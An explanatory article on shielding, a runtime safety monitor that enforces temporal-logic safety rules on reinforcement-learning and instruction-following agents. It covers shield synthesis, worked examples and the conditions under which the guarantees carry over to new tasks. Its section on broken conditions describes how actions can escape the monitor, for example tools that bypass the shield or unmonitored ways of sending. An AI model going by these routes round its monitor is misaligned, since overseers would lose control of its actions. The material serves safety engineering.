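# Safety Rules in Temporal Logic, Kept Separate from the Task, for Agents That Follow Instructions

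## Tasks, safety rules and temporal logic

An instruction-following agent is a robot or program that receives its task at run time, as a sentence or a formula, and acts to carry it out. Its designers cannot list the tasks in advance, but they can usually list some things the agent should never do on any of them, such as running into people or deleting files that have no backup. One proposal is to write these prohibitions once, as formulas of temporal logic (a logic for statements about how things change over time), and keep them separate from the task. A separate component, the shield, checks every action against the formulas before the action takes effect. This raises the question of whether a safety rule written once can hold for every later instruction.

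The concern that an agent can cause harm while obeying orders predates this technique. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Their other example was a "softbot", or software robot, that brought disk use below 90%, as ordered, by deleting irreplaceable files. A designer could try to prevent such harm in each task separately, but Weld and Etzioni pointed out that a general-purpose agent handles many goals, and somebody would have to repeat the work for each one. They preferred standing constraints that outrank any order, so that a softbot should refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files.

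The task specification is the instruction, reward function or formula that defines what the agent should achieve in a particular run. The safety specification is the formula that every run must satisfy, whatever the task.

Separating safety rules from the task is attractive for two kinds of agent. The first is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a policy can take the current task as an extra input, such as the coordinates of a goal or a formula for "fetch the mail, then go to the office". The second is an agent that uses a language model to turn "clear the table" into robot actions, or "answer my unread mail" into tool calls (commands to other software). The two have little in common internally, but both produce a sequence of actions, and a shield can intercept each action before it takes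 effect.

### States, actions and traces

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1}, with a probability that depends on s_t and a_t, and the agent receives a numerical reward r_{t+1}. The agent is trained to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards r_t, each multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

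A designer could build safety into the reward by penalizing each collision. Training then optimizes only the average total reward, in which other rewards can offset the penalty. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple two-dimensional navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a formal check of their networks found inputs on which each agent would behave unsafely.

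Logical formulas are built from statements that are either true or false, but an agent's raw data may be camera images or joint angles. The designer therefore chooses a set of atomic propositions, basic statements such as *holding*, *dropped* or *person nearby*, and a labelling function L that maps each state s to L(s), the set of atomic propositions true in s. For example, L might map a warehouse robot's position and gripper pressure to {holding, in aisle 3}. Safety rules can refer to a state only through these propositions, so a rule about people is ineffective if L fails to register them.

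A run of the agent produces a trace, the sequence of its labels and actions. Safety specifications are conditions on traces. They do not refer to rewards or instructions, so the same formula can be evaluated on a trace from any task.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from the atomic propositions using the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with four operators for time.

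| Formula | Holds at a given step when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬collide: the robot never collides |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F delivered: the parcel arrives sooner or later |
| X p ("next") | p holds at the very next step | X green: the light is green one step from now |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | try U succeed: keep trying until you succeed |

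Here, the future includes the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), this is the convention in computer science, while philosophers tend to use a strict version of "until" that covers only later moments.

The operators become useful when they are nested. For example, G(button → X stopped) means that whenever someone presses the stop button, the robot stands still at the next step. "If button, then X stopped" is the same as "no button, or X stopped", so the formula has the form G(r ∨ X g), which the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues uses as a worked example. A trace satisfies it exactly when, for every position i, either r holds at i or g holds at i + 1.

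### Safety and liveness

In this field, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction informally in 1977. It doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake, so "the robot never parks on blue tiles" is a safety property, while "the ambulance eventually arrives" is a liveness property. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the formal account of liveness and presented it alongside one of safety. They treat a property as the set P of infinite sequences of states that comply with it.

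- P is a safety property if, for every sequence σ outside P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps.

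Two short traces show what this means for a monitor, a program that watches a run step by step. Let the warehouse robot's rule be G ¬dropped, and let the trace begin

{holding}, {holding}, {dropped}.

At the third step the monitor can report a violation, and no later step will make the report wrong. Now let the rule be F delivered, and let the trace begin

{holding}, {holding}, {holding}.

The robot has not yet violated F delivered, because it may still deliver at the fourth step. The same is true after a million steps of driving in circles. If the robot circles forever, it does violate F delivered, but the monitor can never detect the violation.

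A delivery requirement with a deadline, such as "delivered within 100 steps", is a safety property because a monitor can tell at step 100 whether it has been violated. Designers who want a monitor to check something like liveness can often add a deadline, but they have to choose the number of steps.

The "until" operator can make a safety rule require more than its designer intended. Suppose a robot must not open a door until it has permission, and the designer writes ¬open U permitted. By the definition in the table, this also requires that permission eventually comes, which the robot can't ensure and a monitor can't refute. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness but the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The designer probably meant (¬open U permitted) ∨ G ¬open, which is a pure safety property and lets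 the robot wait forever.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P′ be the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of the sequences in which every finite prefix can be extended to a sequence in P. Let L contain every sequence except those that are in P′ but not in P. The intersection of P′ and L is then P. L is a liveness property because any finite sequence either has a continuation in P, which is also in L, or has none, in which case all its continuations fall outside P′ and so are in L. A designer with a mixed requirement can therefore give P′ to the shield and leave L to the task specification. For some properties, such as F delivered, P′ is the set of all sequences, so the shield has nothing to enforce.

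Liveness can still be enforced by other means. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a shield that pushes a policy towards progress. The shield counts how often the agent has passed up a group of helpful actions and raises their probability as the count grows. It needs a map of the environment's possible moves to identify those actions, which a bare monitor does not have.

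### From formula to automaton

A monitor uses a safety automaton because it cannot store an ever-longer trace and re-evaluate the formula from the beginning at each step. The automaton has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a transition function that gives the next memory state for each new element of the trace, and a list of which memory states are safe. The trace satisfies the rule if the automaton visits only safe memory states.

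*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives an example that suits a software agent well, a policy that prohibits sending messages after reading a file. With one operation per step, the LTL formula is G(read → G ¬send). The formula can be converted into an automaton using the LTL law that G p is equivalent to p ∧ X G p, meaning that "always p" is the same as "p now, and always p from the next step on". The law splits a formula into a condition to check now and an obligation to carry forward. Each distinct obligation becomes one of the automaton's memory states.

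The obligation starts as the whole formula and stays the same until the agent reads a file. The read adds G ¬send, which already implies the original formula, so the obligation becomes G ¬send alone. After that, a send makes the obligation permanently false, and any other operation leaves it unchanged. The automaton therefore needs two safe states, "no file read yet" and "file read", plus an unsafe state that it can never leave. Given the trace *send, read, compute, send*, it stays in "no file read yet" at the first send, moves to "file read" at the read, stays there at the compute, and rejects the second send because its state records the earlier read.

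Some rules need no such memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, which can be checked from the current state alone. Their other example, that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, needs an automaton that counts how long the valve has been open. Algorithms can automatically test whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property and, if it does, build the automaton.

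Schneider warned that the two-state automaton captures the informal rule only if the proposition *send* covers every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor must also observe every step, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it.

Even with perfect inputs, detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider's monitors prevent violations by halting the program just before the forbidden step, but halting cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting does work if the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. The problem is worse for physical agents. A car speeding toward a cliff will go over if it is too close to stop, whatever the monitor does.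 A shield has to intervene earlier, so it uses a model of the environment to work out beforehand which situations make a violation unavoidable.

### Origins

Temporal logic began in philosophy, with Arthur Prior's work on tense and determinism in the 1950s. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted it to computer programs, especially those that run without end, such as operating systems. His only basic operators were F and G. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) recounts that later program logics added "next" and "until", although Hans Kamp had already studied "until" in his 1968 dissertation.

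Control engineers came to a similar idea in a different way. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham described a machine as a generator of event sequences and built a supervisor from a recogniser of the permitted sequences. In a survey two years later, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, they wrote that the model's main advantage was that it separates the machine from its control.

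Weld and Etzioni rejected temporal logic for their agents because proving each action harmless would take too much computation. Their constraint *dont-disturb*(C) forbids any action that makes C false where it was true at the start, which in LTL is C → G C. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent only to undo such changes by the end, and the user's goal takes precedence over it. A planner could check both constraints with little computation, but only if the agent knew the world completely and nothing else changed it.

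Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce secrecy in the strict sense, because whether a run leaks information depends on what other runs would have looked like.

In 2015, Bloem and others proposed automatically computing a shield from a specification and attaching it to a finished system. Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, applied the idea to reinforcement learning and required the safety specification to hold both during and after learning. They compute the shield before training from the safety specification and a coarse finite model of the environment, without using the reward.

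## How a shield is computed

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two players in a game, which lets them work out in advance which situations make a violation unavoidable. The agent's side wins if the run never violates the safety specification. The shield is essentially a table of the moves after which the agent's side can still win.

### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

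The construction takes two inputs. The first is the safety specification, given as a safety automaton with a set Q of memory states and a subset F of safe states. The second is the abstraction, a simplified finite model of the environment that the designer usually has to write by hand.

Formally, the abstraction is also a safety automaton, with its own states Q_M and safe states F_M, and it reads the same sequence of labels and actions. It stays in F_M as long as the run looks possible in the environment. The only firm requirement is that every trace of the real environment keeps the automaton in F_M, so the abstraction may also permit behaviour that never occurs. It needs no probabilities, and it can be finite even when the environment has infinitely many states.

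An algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. A game state g is a pair (q, q_M), with one state from each automaton. In each round, the environment picks a label l and the agent's side responds with an action a. Both automata read l and a and move to their next states, which form the next game state, δ(g, l, a). The game treats the environment as an opponent, even though it may not be hostile, to cover the worst behaviour that the abstraction permits.

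A game state counts as safe if q is in F or q_M is outside F_M. Under the second condition, the agent's side wins whenever the environment does something the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues include this condition because a shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. The drawback is that once the real environment departs from the abstraction, the game counts as a win whatever happens next, so the shield lets every action through.

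The next job is to find the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent's side can stay safe forever. The standard method starts with all the safe game states and deletes the hopeless ones:

W₀ = all safe game states

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

The algorithm deletes a state if the environment can produce a label for which every action leads out of the current set. Deleting a state can leave other states with no safe action, so the algorithm makes repeated passes until one deletes nothing. It always stops because the game has finitely many states.

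The shield's table follows directly. In game state g, after label l, the set of allowed actions is

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where A is the set of all actions. W already contains all the planning ahead, so at run time the shield only has to keep track of g and look up one entry.

If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) gives two examples in which the environment controls a proposition p, the agent controls q, and q is true at the start. Under the rule G(p ↔ X q), the agent only has to copy the previous value of p. Under G(X p ↔ q), it would have to match the value the environment gives p one step later. A monitor can check both rules equally well, but no agent can guarantee the second, because that would require predicting what the environment will do.

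### A cart near a cliff

In a small example, a cart has a position from 0 to 4 and a speed from 0 to 2, and everything from cell 5 onwards is a cliff. At each step the agent can brake, hold or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits. The cart then moves forward by its new speed. The rule is G ¬cliff. Its automaton has only one safe memory state and the environment has no choices, so a game state is a pair (position, speed), and there are 15 such pairs on the track.

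The first pass looks for states in which every action sends the cart over the edge. In (4, 2), braking lowers the speed to 1 and takes the cart to cell 5, while holding or accelerating takes it to cell 6, so the algorithm deletes (4, 2). In every other state, at least one action keeps the cart on the track. From (3, 2), for example, braking leads to (4, 1), and braking again leads to (4, 0), where the cart can stand still.

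The second pass looks for states in which every action leads either to the cliff or to (4, 2). The cart can reach (4, 2) from (2, 1) by accelerating, and from (2, 2) by holding or accelerating. In both states it can brake instead, so the pass deletes nothing and the algorithm stops. W contains the other 14 states, and the table of allowed actions is:

| Position | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
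| 0 | all | all | all |
| 1 | all | all | all |
| 2 | all | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | all | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | brake, hold | brake | none (lost) |

The shield forbids accelerating in state (2, 1), two steps before the cart would crash. Accelerating takes the cart to cell 4 at speed 2, and at the next step it goes over the cliff whatever the agent does. A checker that looked only one step ahead would permit the action, because cell 4 is still on the track.

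With a top speed of 3, the same track needs one more pass. The first pass deletes (3, 3), (4, 2) and (4, 3). The second deletes (2, 3), because from there even braking takes the cart to (4, 2). The third deletes nothing.

The abstraction can matter as much as the rule. Suppose a cautious designer adds that the brakes may fail at any step and leave the speed unchanged. The environment can now make them fail every time, so a moving cart may never stop. Every state with a speed above 0 is lost, and the shield never lets a stationary cart start moving. The computation is right about the worst case, but the cart is useless. (Shields that work with probabilities and tolerate a small risk can avoid this.)

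### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can use the table before or after the agent decides. A preemptive shield looks up the set of allowed actions before the decision and passes it to the agent, which picks one. In state (2, 1), the cart's agent would receive {brake, hold}.

A post-posed shield checks each action a after the agent proposes it. If δ(g, l, a) is in W, the shield passes a on. Otherwise it substitutes some a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W. For example, if the agent proposes to accelerate in (2, 1), the shield substitutes braking or holding.

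A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a set of available actions that changes from step to step. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that someone else has already trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the agent has to record some reward for each proposal the shield rejects, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can record a penalty, which teaches it to avoid the action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never proposes it. Or it can record the reward that the substitute action earned, which gives it no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

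The proofs don't depend on which safe action the shield substitutes, but performance may. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects shields to standard training code and leaves the choice to the user. The suggested options include a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action with the highest value by the agent's estimates. Braking would work for the cart, since the table allows it in all 14 winning states.

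The names vary between papers. Pranger and Könighofer call the two arrangements pre-shields and post-shields. Anand and colleagues make a different distinction, using "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding at run time.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues give short proofs that the shield enforces the specification and never blocks an action unnecessarily.

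To see that the shield is correct, suppose the game is in a state of W. Whatever label comes next, at least one action leads back into W, because otherwise the algorithm would have deleted the state. The agent therefore always has an allowed action. The shield allows only actions that lead into W, so the next game state is also in W. Since the run starts in W, it stays there forever by induction.

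Every state in W is safe in the game, meaning that either the specification's automaton is in a safe memory state or the environment has departed from the abstraction. If the abstraction is sound, the environment never departs from it, so the automaton visits only safe memory states and the trace satisfies the formula. This argument holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, which makes it interesting for tasks that nobody foresaw.

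To show that the shield interferes minimally, suppose it blocks an action. The action leads out of W, so from there the environment can force a violation using only moves that the abstraction permits. Since the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps. An environment that picks uniformly at random among all permitted moves therefore has a nonzero probability of causing a violation, whatever the agent does after the blocked action. The shield cannot rule out this environment, because it is consistent with the abstraction and with everything the shield has observed. A shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety there.

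Minimal interference is thus relative to the abstraction the designer wrote down. The shield blocks only what it must under that abstraction, but a vague abstraction gives a restrictive shield. Even the shield for the cart with unreliable brakes is minimally interfering in this sense.

### The water tank

In the cart example the environment had no choices and the rule needed no memory. The worked example of Alshiekh and colleagues has both complications. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the specification is

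G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps, three in all. The third line is the same rule for opening.

Combining the automaton for this formula with the abstraction of the tank gives a game with 602 states, counting all violations as a single error state and all departures from the abstraction as a single winning state. Most of the states are in the winning region. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6. It would then rise from 93 to 99, which the rule still permits, but from 94 it could reach 100.

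When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. From 4 the level falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 the tank could run dry. In some states the shield forbids closing the valve even though the level might stay the same and no harm would follow, because the abstraction permits an outflow and the game must account for it.

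Which actions are safe depends on the valve's recent history as well as the water level. At 95 litres, a valve that has already been open for three seconds can stay open for one more, because the level will be at most 97 and the valve can then close. A closed valve must not open at the same level, because it could not close again in time. The shield tracks this history in the specification's part of the game state, so Alshiekh and colleagues assume in general that the learning agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. A post-posed shield also can't always rely on a fixed fallback action. In the tank, opening the valve is dangerous near the top and closing it is dangerous near the bottom.

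### What the computation costs

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the tank in under a second on a desktop computer. Shields for a robot on a 9×9 grid and for a simulated car took 2 seconds each. These times are far below the theoretical worst case.

Computing a system that satisfies an arbitrary LTL formula, no matter what its environment does, is 2EXPTIME-complete. Roughly, the running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest cases. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) traces this growth to two steps of the standard method. The formula's translation into a nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making that automaton deterministic can enlarge it exponentially again.

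*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) explains that safety formulas lead to safety games like the ones above, which are far easier to solve than the games for full LTL. The automaton can still be huge, however. Arteche and Hermo (2024), in *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL*, report that the complexity of the overall problem lies somewhere between exponential and doubly exponential time. Two earlier papers, including their own from 2021, had claimed exact answers, but both proofs were wrong.

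When a designer has a few short rules, the size of the abstraction is usually the bigger problem. The cart has two variables and 15 states, but a machine with ten variables that take ten values each has ten billion. The best remedy is to include only the features that bear on the rule. The tank's shield, for example, ignores the heater's energy consumption, even though the agent is trying to minimize it. Software can also represent large sets of states as compact Boolean formulas, called binary decision diagrams, instead of listing every state.

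For some rules, the algorithm can work in stages. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) deals with systems that have limits on position, velocity (the change in position) and so on. The method first finds the positions from which the system can respect the position limits, then considers only those positions when handling the velocity limits. The paper proves that this gives the same maximally permissive strategy as solving everything at once, although in the worst case it saves no time.

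A person still has to write the abstraction. Pranger and Könighofer describe this as the main remaining obstacle, now that their software handles the connection to training code. Writing it takes skill in a specialized modelling language and judgement about which details are irrelevant to safety. The software generates the models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, but users with other environments have to build their own.

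### Rules about numbers

To use a proposition such as *level < 100* in ordinary LTL, the designer has to divide the range of possible numbers into finitely many pieces. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) lets the specification contain numerical comparisons directly and leaves the division to an algorithm. "Modulo theories" means that the specification's basic statements come from a mathematical theory, such as integer arithmetic.

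In their running example, the environment supplies an integer x at each step and the agent responds with an integer y. Two conditions must hold at every step:

(x < 10) → X(y > 9)

(x ≥ 10) → (y ≤ x)

The algorithm replaces the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with three propositions. This alone would lose the constraints between the comparisons. For instance, if x is below 10, no y can be both greater than 9 and at most x. The algorithm therefore works out which combinations of truth values the agent can bring about for each range of x, and adds these facts to the formula. The result is an ordinary LTL formula, which leads to a finite game as before. When the shield needs to correct the agent, a solver turns a safe combination of truth values back into a number.

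Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent responds with 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The shield leaves the first four responses unchanged. At the fifth step, the response y must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only value that meets both conditions.

If several safe values exist, the solver can choose the one closest to the agent's proposal. On 13 specifications from an earlier study, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a safe output, against 0.56 for the earlier method. Their algorithm can save time by merging some ranges of x, which keeps the shield correct but may make it reject harmless proposals. In the running example, a simplified shield that receives x = 0 replaces the harmless proposal y = 2 with a value such as −1.

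The approach works only for theories in which a solver can always answer certain questions about whether suitable values exist. Integer arithmetic with addition and comparison qualifies, but not if unrestricted multiplication is also allowed.

### Rules that change at run time

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule about where it must not be. Recomputing the shield from scratch every time may take too long, and preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. In the experiments in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), the robot's field of view has 400 cells even at the coarsest resolution. Any subset of them might contain obstacles, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications.

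Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield per cell. When the robot sees obstacles in certain cells, the software allows only the actions that all of those cells' shields allow. This intersection can contain dead ends, so it is not yet a shield. For example, a corridor might fork, with one obstacle down the left branch and another down the right. At the fork, the shield for the left obstacle allows only a right turn and the shield for the right obstacle allows only a left turn, so no action satisfies both. The software therefore deletes the fork, then any state from which the robot can't avoid the fork, and so on, using the same kind of loop that computes an ordinary winning region.

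The combined shield is exactly as permissive as one computed from scratch. Any strategy that respects both rules respects each one separately, so it uses only actions that both shields allow. Intersecting the shields therefore removes no action that such a strategy could use, and it leaves the loop far fewer moves to examine.

The preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided space. Updating the shield then took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. This is still slow for a robot modeled as making a new decision every tenth of a second. A physical robot would have to pause or move more slowly while the shield updated.

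Changing shields mid-run creates a further danger, because an action that is safe under the old rules may lead to a state with no safe action under the new ones. Corsi and colleagues handle this by treating everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the old shield stays in force until a later shield has one. They prove that this method keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles don't move. The method doesn't ensure progress, and the robot sometimes got stuck in their simulations.

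### Making sure something good happens

A robot that is stuck satisfies every safety rule. To get it moving again, a shield would have to enforce a liveness property, and the table of allowed actions is poorly suited to that. A shield that blocks only fatal actions has to let the robot wait another step whenever it could still reach its goal afterward.

Anand and colleagues replace the table with what they call a strategy template, which they compute from the environment's graph of possible moves. It puts three kinds of restriction on the agent's actions:

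- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to states that offer an action from a *live group*, it must keep taking actions from that group.

The shield, called a STAR, adjusts the probabilities with which a policy randomly chooses actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For each action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of opportunities the agent has missed since it last took an action from that group. For co-live actions, it subtracts γ times the number of past uses. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

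For example, suppose a policy moves towards the goal with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.9, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After 8 missed opportunities, the agent is equally likely to move or wait. If it kept waiting, the probability of waiting would fall to the threshold θ after 170 misses, and the agent would then be certain to move. γ controls how strongly the shield pushes the agent towards the goal. In grid-world tests, higher values made the robot visit its required region more often but reduced the reward it collected elsewhere.

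Anand and colleagues prove that, when the graph of moves is correct, the agent satisfies its liveness property from any state in the winning region. They computed such shields for a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states in about an hour. They also tried the method without such a proof on a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables. The policy had learned to land without crashing, but not on any particular spot, and the shield had to bring the lander down on a randomly placed helipad. The shield's model tracked only the lander's horizontal and vertical position on a 60×60 grid, and assumed that each engine command moved it exactly one cell.

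Out of 200 runs, the policy landed on the helipad in 10.5% without a shield, in 31% with a shield that enforced only safety, and in 87% with a STAR and a well-chosen γ. The lander drifts and tilts in ways that the grid leaves out, so the model breaks the requirement that an abstraction must permit everything the environment can do. The experiment is good evidence that a very crude model can steer a policy towards a goal, but the 13% of runs that missed the helipad show that such a model can't guarantee the shield's success, which has to be measured instead.

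## Why the guarantee can carry over to new tasks

The proof that a shield is correct doesn't refer to any task, and it holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions. A new instruction changes only how the agent chooses, so the proof still applies.

The argument can be stated as a theorem about a shield computed from a safety specification and an abstraction. Under five conditions, every run of the shielded agent satisfies the specification, whatever policy the agent follows.

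The theorem holds for any policy, including one that picks actions at random, depends on the whole history of the run, or changes halfway through. An instruction-following agent has a policy π(a | s, τ), which gives the probability of action a in state s under task τ. For each fixed τ this is an ordinary policy, so the theorem applies to it, even if the designer computed the shield before anyone had thought of τ. The theorem also applies when the agent misreads its instruction or a person gives a harmful one.

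Alshiekh and colleagues considered a single task, with a policy that keeps changing as the agent learns. The same mathematics covers many tasks, because switching tasks is another change of policy.

Testing supports a much weaker claim. If an agent completes 100 randomly chosen tasks without a violation, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that its violation rate on such tasks is below about 3%. The bound doesn't apply to kinds of task that weren't in the test, which are the ones that matter here.

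### Tasks that break the conditions

The guarantee is only as good as its five conditions, and a new task can break any of them.

The labels must be correct. Suppose a robot must never drive within a metre of a person, and its camera software recognizes people who are standing or walking. A new task sends it to a garage, where a mechanic is lying under a car with only her legs showing. The labelling function leaves out *person nearby*, so the shield lets the robot drive on.

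The abstraction must permit everything the real environment can do. In the example of the cart near a cliff, cell 3 at speed 2 was a safe state because braking slowed the cart at once. Suppose a new task loads the cart with bricks, and the brakes now take effect one step late. From the same state, the cart rolls two more cells and goes over the edge, even though the shield allowed only braking. A designer can prevent this by assuming late brakes from the start, but then the shield also restricts an empty cart more than necessary. Adding a proposition *heavy load* lets the shield assume late brakes only for a loaded cart, but the designer has to anticipate heavy loads.

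Software can at least detect when the environment has departed from the abstraction, because the abstraction's automaton then leaves its safe states. The software could then stop the robot and call a person instead of letting every action through. In the bricks example, however, it would detect the problem only as the cart went over the edge.

The run must start inside the winning region. This condition fails if the new task is "take over this cart" and a person has already driven the cart to the last cell at full speed. In continuous operation the condition holds automatically, because each shielded task ends inside the winning region and the next one begins there.

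Every action must pass through the shield. A shield that checks wheel commands gives no protection when a new task adds a tool such as an arm whose commands go straight to the motors. Similarly, a software agent given a tool for running scripts may be able to send messages in a way that the proposition *send* doesn't cover.

Finally, the rule must be a safety property. Suppose the owner also wants the robot to eventually return every borrowed ladder to its hook. The robot always did this under the old tasks, because each task ended in the storeroom. If a new task is to patrol the building indefinitely, the robot can postpone the return forever, and a table of allowed actions can't prevent that unless the owner adds a deadline.

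Many new tasks break none of these conditions. A new destination, a different order of deliveries or an unusual route does not change the labels, the equipment or the physics of the building. The guarantee carries over in full to such tasks, even if the policy has never seen anything like them and performs them badly. When a task introduces a new object, tool or hazard, someone has to check the conditions again.

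### Memory that outlasts an instruction

Some rules connect one task to the next. Suppose a cart that has carried chemicals must go through the wash before it carries food:

G(chemicals → ((¬food U washed) ∨ G ¬food))

After any step with chemicals on board, the cart must not carry food until it is washed. If it is never washed, it must never carry food again. This is a safety property, and its automaton needs two safe memory states, "clean" and "contaminated".

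The first instruction is to take solvent to bay 3, and it produces the trace

{chemicals}, {chemicals}, {}.

The second is to take bread to the canteen:

{}, {food}, {food}.

Each trace satisfies the formula on its own, but the joined trace violates it at the fifth step, when bread goes into an unwashed cart.

The automaton therefore has to keep running when the instruction changes. This is easy to get wrong because training software usually resets everything at the start of each attempt at a task. That is correct in a simulator, where the cart is reset too, but a new instruction doesn't clean a real cart. If the software resets the automaton to "clean" when the instruction changes, the shield permits the bread. This can happen even when all the labels are right and the abstraction is sound, because the shield's record of the game state is false.

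A power cut can erase the memory in the same way, and an hour of manual driving with the shield off can leave it out of date. If two robots share the cart, both shields have to use a single record kept for the cart. When the history is unknown, the shield for this rule can safely start in the "contaminated" state, though this may cause one unnecessary wash.

The policy needs this information, just as it needed the valve's history in the water-tank example. Without it, loading bread would sometimes work and sometimes fail, and the policy could not learn why.

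Standard patterns can help designers write such rules, but only if the pattern fits. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teams of robots that includes an operator called EachReq. "α EachReq β" requires β to happen before each separate occurrence of α and after the previous occurrence of α. Writing the rule as "food EachReq washed" would be wrong in two ways. It would require an unnecessary wash between two loads of bread, and it would permit the sequence *washed, chemicals, food*, because a wash comes before the food with no other food in between. The original formula avoids both mistakes because the chemicals trigger the obligation to wash.

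### Safe but unsuccessful

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will complete the task. If the wash is out of order, the shield keeps the bread out of the contaminated cart, so the canteen gets no bread. A useful measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the safety specification. A robot that never moves usually has no violations, but its safe success rate is zero.

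Some tasks contradict the rule outright, such as an order to park the cart beyond the cliff edge. Others conflict with it only in certain situations, such as an order to bring the bread by noon when the cart is contaminated and the wash takes until one o'clock. In both cases, no policy could do the task without breaking the rule.

A policy can also fail at a task that is compatible with the rule. Suppose training taught it the shortest way to deliver bread but nothing about washing the cart. It proposes loading the bread, the shield blocks the action, and the policy proposes it again. The shield only removes options, so it can't send the cart to be washed, but a policy that washed the cart first would succeed under the same shield.

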